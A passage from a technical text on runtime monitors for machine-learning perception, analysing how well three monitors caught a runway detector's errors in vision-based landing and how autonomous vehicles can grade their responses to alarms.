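In April 2026, Dario and colleagues used the three measures to compare monitors for a runway detector. In vision-based landing, a computer works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the camera image. Their detector was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a common object detector, trained on LARD, a dataset made up largely of synthetic views from Google Earth Studio.

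Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the system's operating conditions. Dario and colleagues removed the rest, trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used five other runways for validation. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together. An image with any false or missed detection counted as an error.

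By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. That is slightly too low to be consistent with its published recall of 78.1%. Each image contains exactly one runway, so that recall implies that the detector missed the runway in at least 21.9% of the images.

The monitors checked each image in sequence:

1. The operational domain monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude, not the image. It required, for example, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and a roll of at most 10 degrees. It could not check the weather, because the dataset does not record it.
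2. The OOD monitor applied the four limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges described earlier.
3. The model-scope monitor was a box monitor on the detector's last layer, built only from correct detections.

The table gives the published safety gain and availability cost. The other columns are calculated from them, counting images that the detector got wrong as positives.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Availability cost | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Error rate on accepted images |
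|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | 20.2% |
| Operational domain | 0.046 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Domain and OOD | 0.074 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 21% | 19.5% |
| Domain and scope | 0.074 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 27% | 17.6% |
| OOD and scope | 0.071 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 26% | 18.0% |
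| All three | 0.097 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 24% | 17.7% |

Random alarms would have a precision of 20.2%, and the operational domain and OOD monitors were barely better than that at predicting errors. The model-scope monitor caught about as many errors as either of them, with less than half as many false alarms.

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors but rejected 39% of the images that the detector got right. The error rate on accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Without the OOD monitor, the domain and model-scope monitors achieved the same result with a third fewer false alarms.

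The three monitors catch different errors, but no more so than they would if their alarms were unrelated. Unrelated monitors with the same individual rates would together catch 51% of the errors and reject 40% of the correct predictions, close to the measured 48% and 39%. Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because the safety gain of a combination is nearly the sum of the separate gains, but unrelated monitors would show the same pattern.

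In a second test, Dario and colleagues added five kinds of corruption to the images, each at three strengths. They left out the operational domain monitor because the corruption did not change the aircraft's position. Each pair of figures below gives recall first and then the false positive rate, again calculated from the published results.

| Corruption | Detector's error rate | OOD monitor | Model-scope monitor |
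|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 20% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor rejected every image with medium defocus blur or strong noise, which prevented all the errors but left the system with no predictions to use. In medium fog, it was slightly more likely to reject a correct prediction than a wrong one.

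The model-scope monitor did worst on strong noise, presumably because it checks the values behind each detected runway and has nothing to check when the detector finds no runway.

Dario and colleagues accept that the monitors reject many corrupted images because such images are rare. Most false alarms would then occur on ordinary images, where all three monitors together had a false positive rate of 39%. If the detector were correct on ten independent images from one approach, at least one would still raise a false alarm 99% of the time with all three monitors, and 58% of the time with the model-scope monitor alone. Successive images from one approach are similar, so the real percentages would be lower. An aircraft that responded to every alarm with a go-around, in which it abandons the approach and climbs away, would still seldom land. Each go-around also uses fuel and requires another approach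 with the same detector. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### What aviation and road vehicle guidance asks for

Guidance for both aviation and road vehicles relies on the operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper, quoted by Dario and colleagues, defines it as the conditions under which a machine learning component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including limits on environment, place and time of day. They say the agency also recommends that training data represent this domain and stresses the need to detect OOD inputs. The idea came from road vehicles, and SAE International's J3016 standard, revised in 2021, defines it for automated driving systems.

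These definitions do not set a permitted false alarm rate, so engineers have to derive one from their own system's safety analysis. An operational domain monitor is the easiest to justify to a certifier because its limits are explicit. In the landing test, however, staying within those limits was a poor indicator of whether the detector was right. A system whose monitor meets the guidance may therefore still need a second monitor to catch the model's errors.

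### Matching the response to the alarm

A system can keep a loose threshold and high recall if most alarms trigger only a mild response. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, because stopping for every object would make the car nearly unusable. A monitor can grade its alarms in the same way, as the farm camera does with its warning zones.

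| Response | When it suits | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Weak or brief evidence of a problem | A few seconds |
| Use another sensor or a sharper image | A camera fault, or doubt about one part of the image | Computing time and energy |
| Hand over to a person | A lasting problem, with time to react | An interruption, and perhaps slower responses later |
| Stop | Strong evidence and no better option | A long delay, and a hazard in fast traffic |

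Suppose an alarm at the loose threshold from the earlier example slows the vehicle, which delays it by three seconds, and an alarm at the strict threshold stops it, which delays it by a minute. Of the 495 false alarms, 445 only slow the vehicle and 50 stop it, for a total delay of 72 minutes. If every false alarm stopped the vehicle, the total delay would be more than eight hours. The system still responds to 95 of the 100 errors, but for 19 of them it only slows the vehicle.

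The protection against those 19 errors depends on the vehicle. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 100 to 70 km/h cuts it by about half. The lower speed also gives the monitor more frames to confirm or cancel the alarm before the vehicle reaches the object.

The best response also depends on the cause. If a camera has failed, a backup sensor can often supply the missing information. If the image is foggy, software can remove some of the haze and the model can try again. Neither helps with an object of an unknown type, because the model has no correct label for it however clear the image is. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise against responding to new objects in ways that depend on a better prediction. Another sensor is more useful for some tasks than others. A laser scanner can confirm that something is in the road, but it cannot read the speed limit on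 a sign.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a classifier that can't distinguish a car from a truck could report the less specific label "vehicle". If the car using the classifier would brake the same way for both, the alarm then has almost no effect on its driving.
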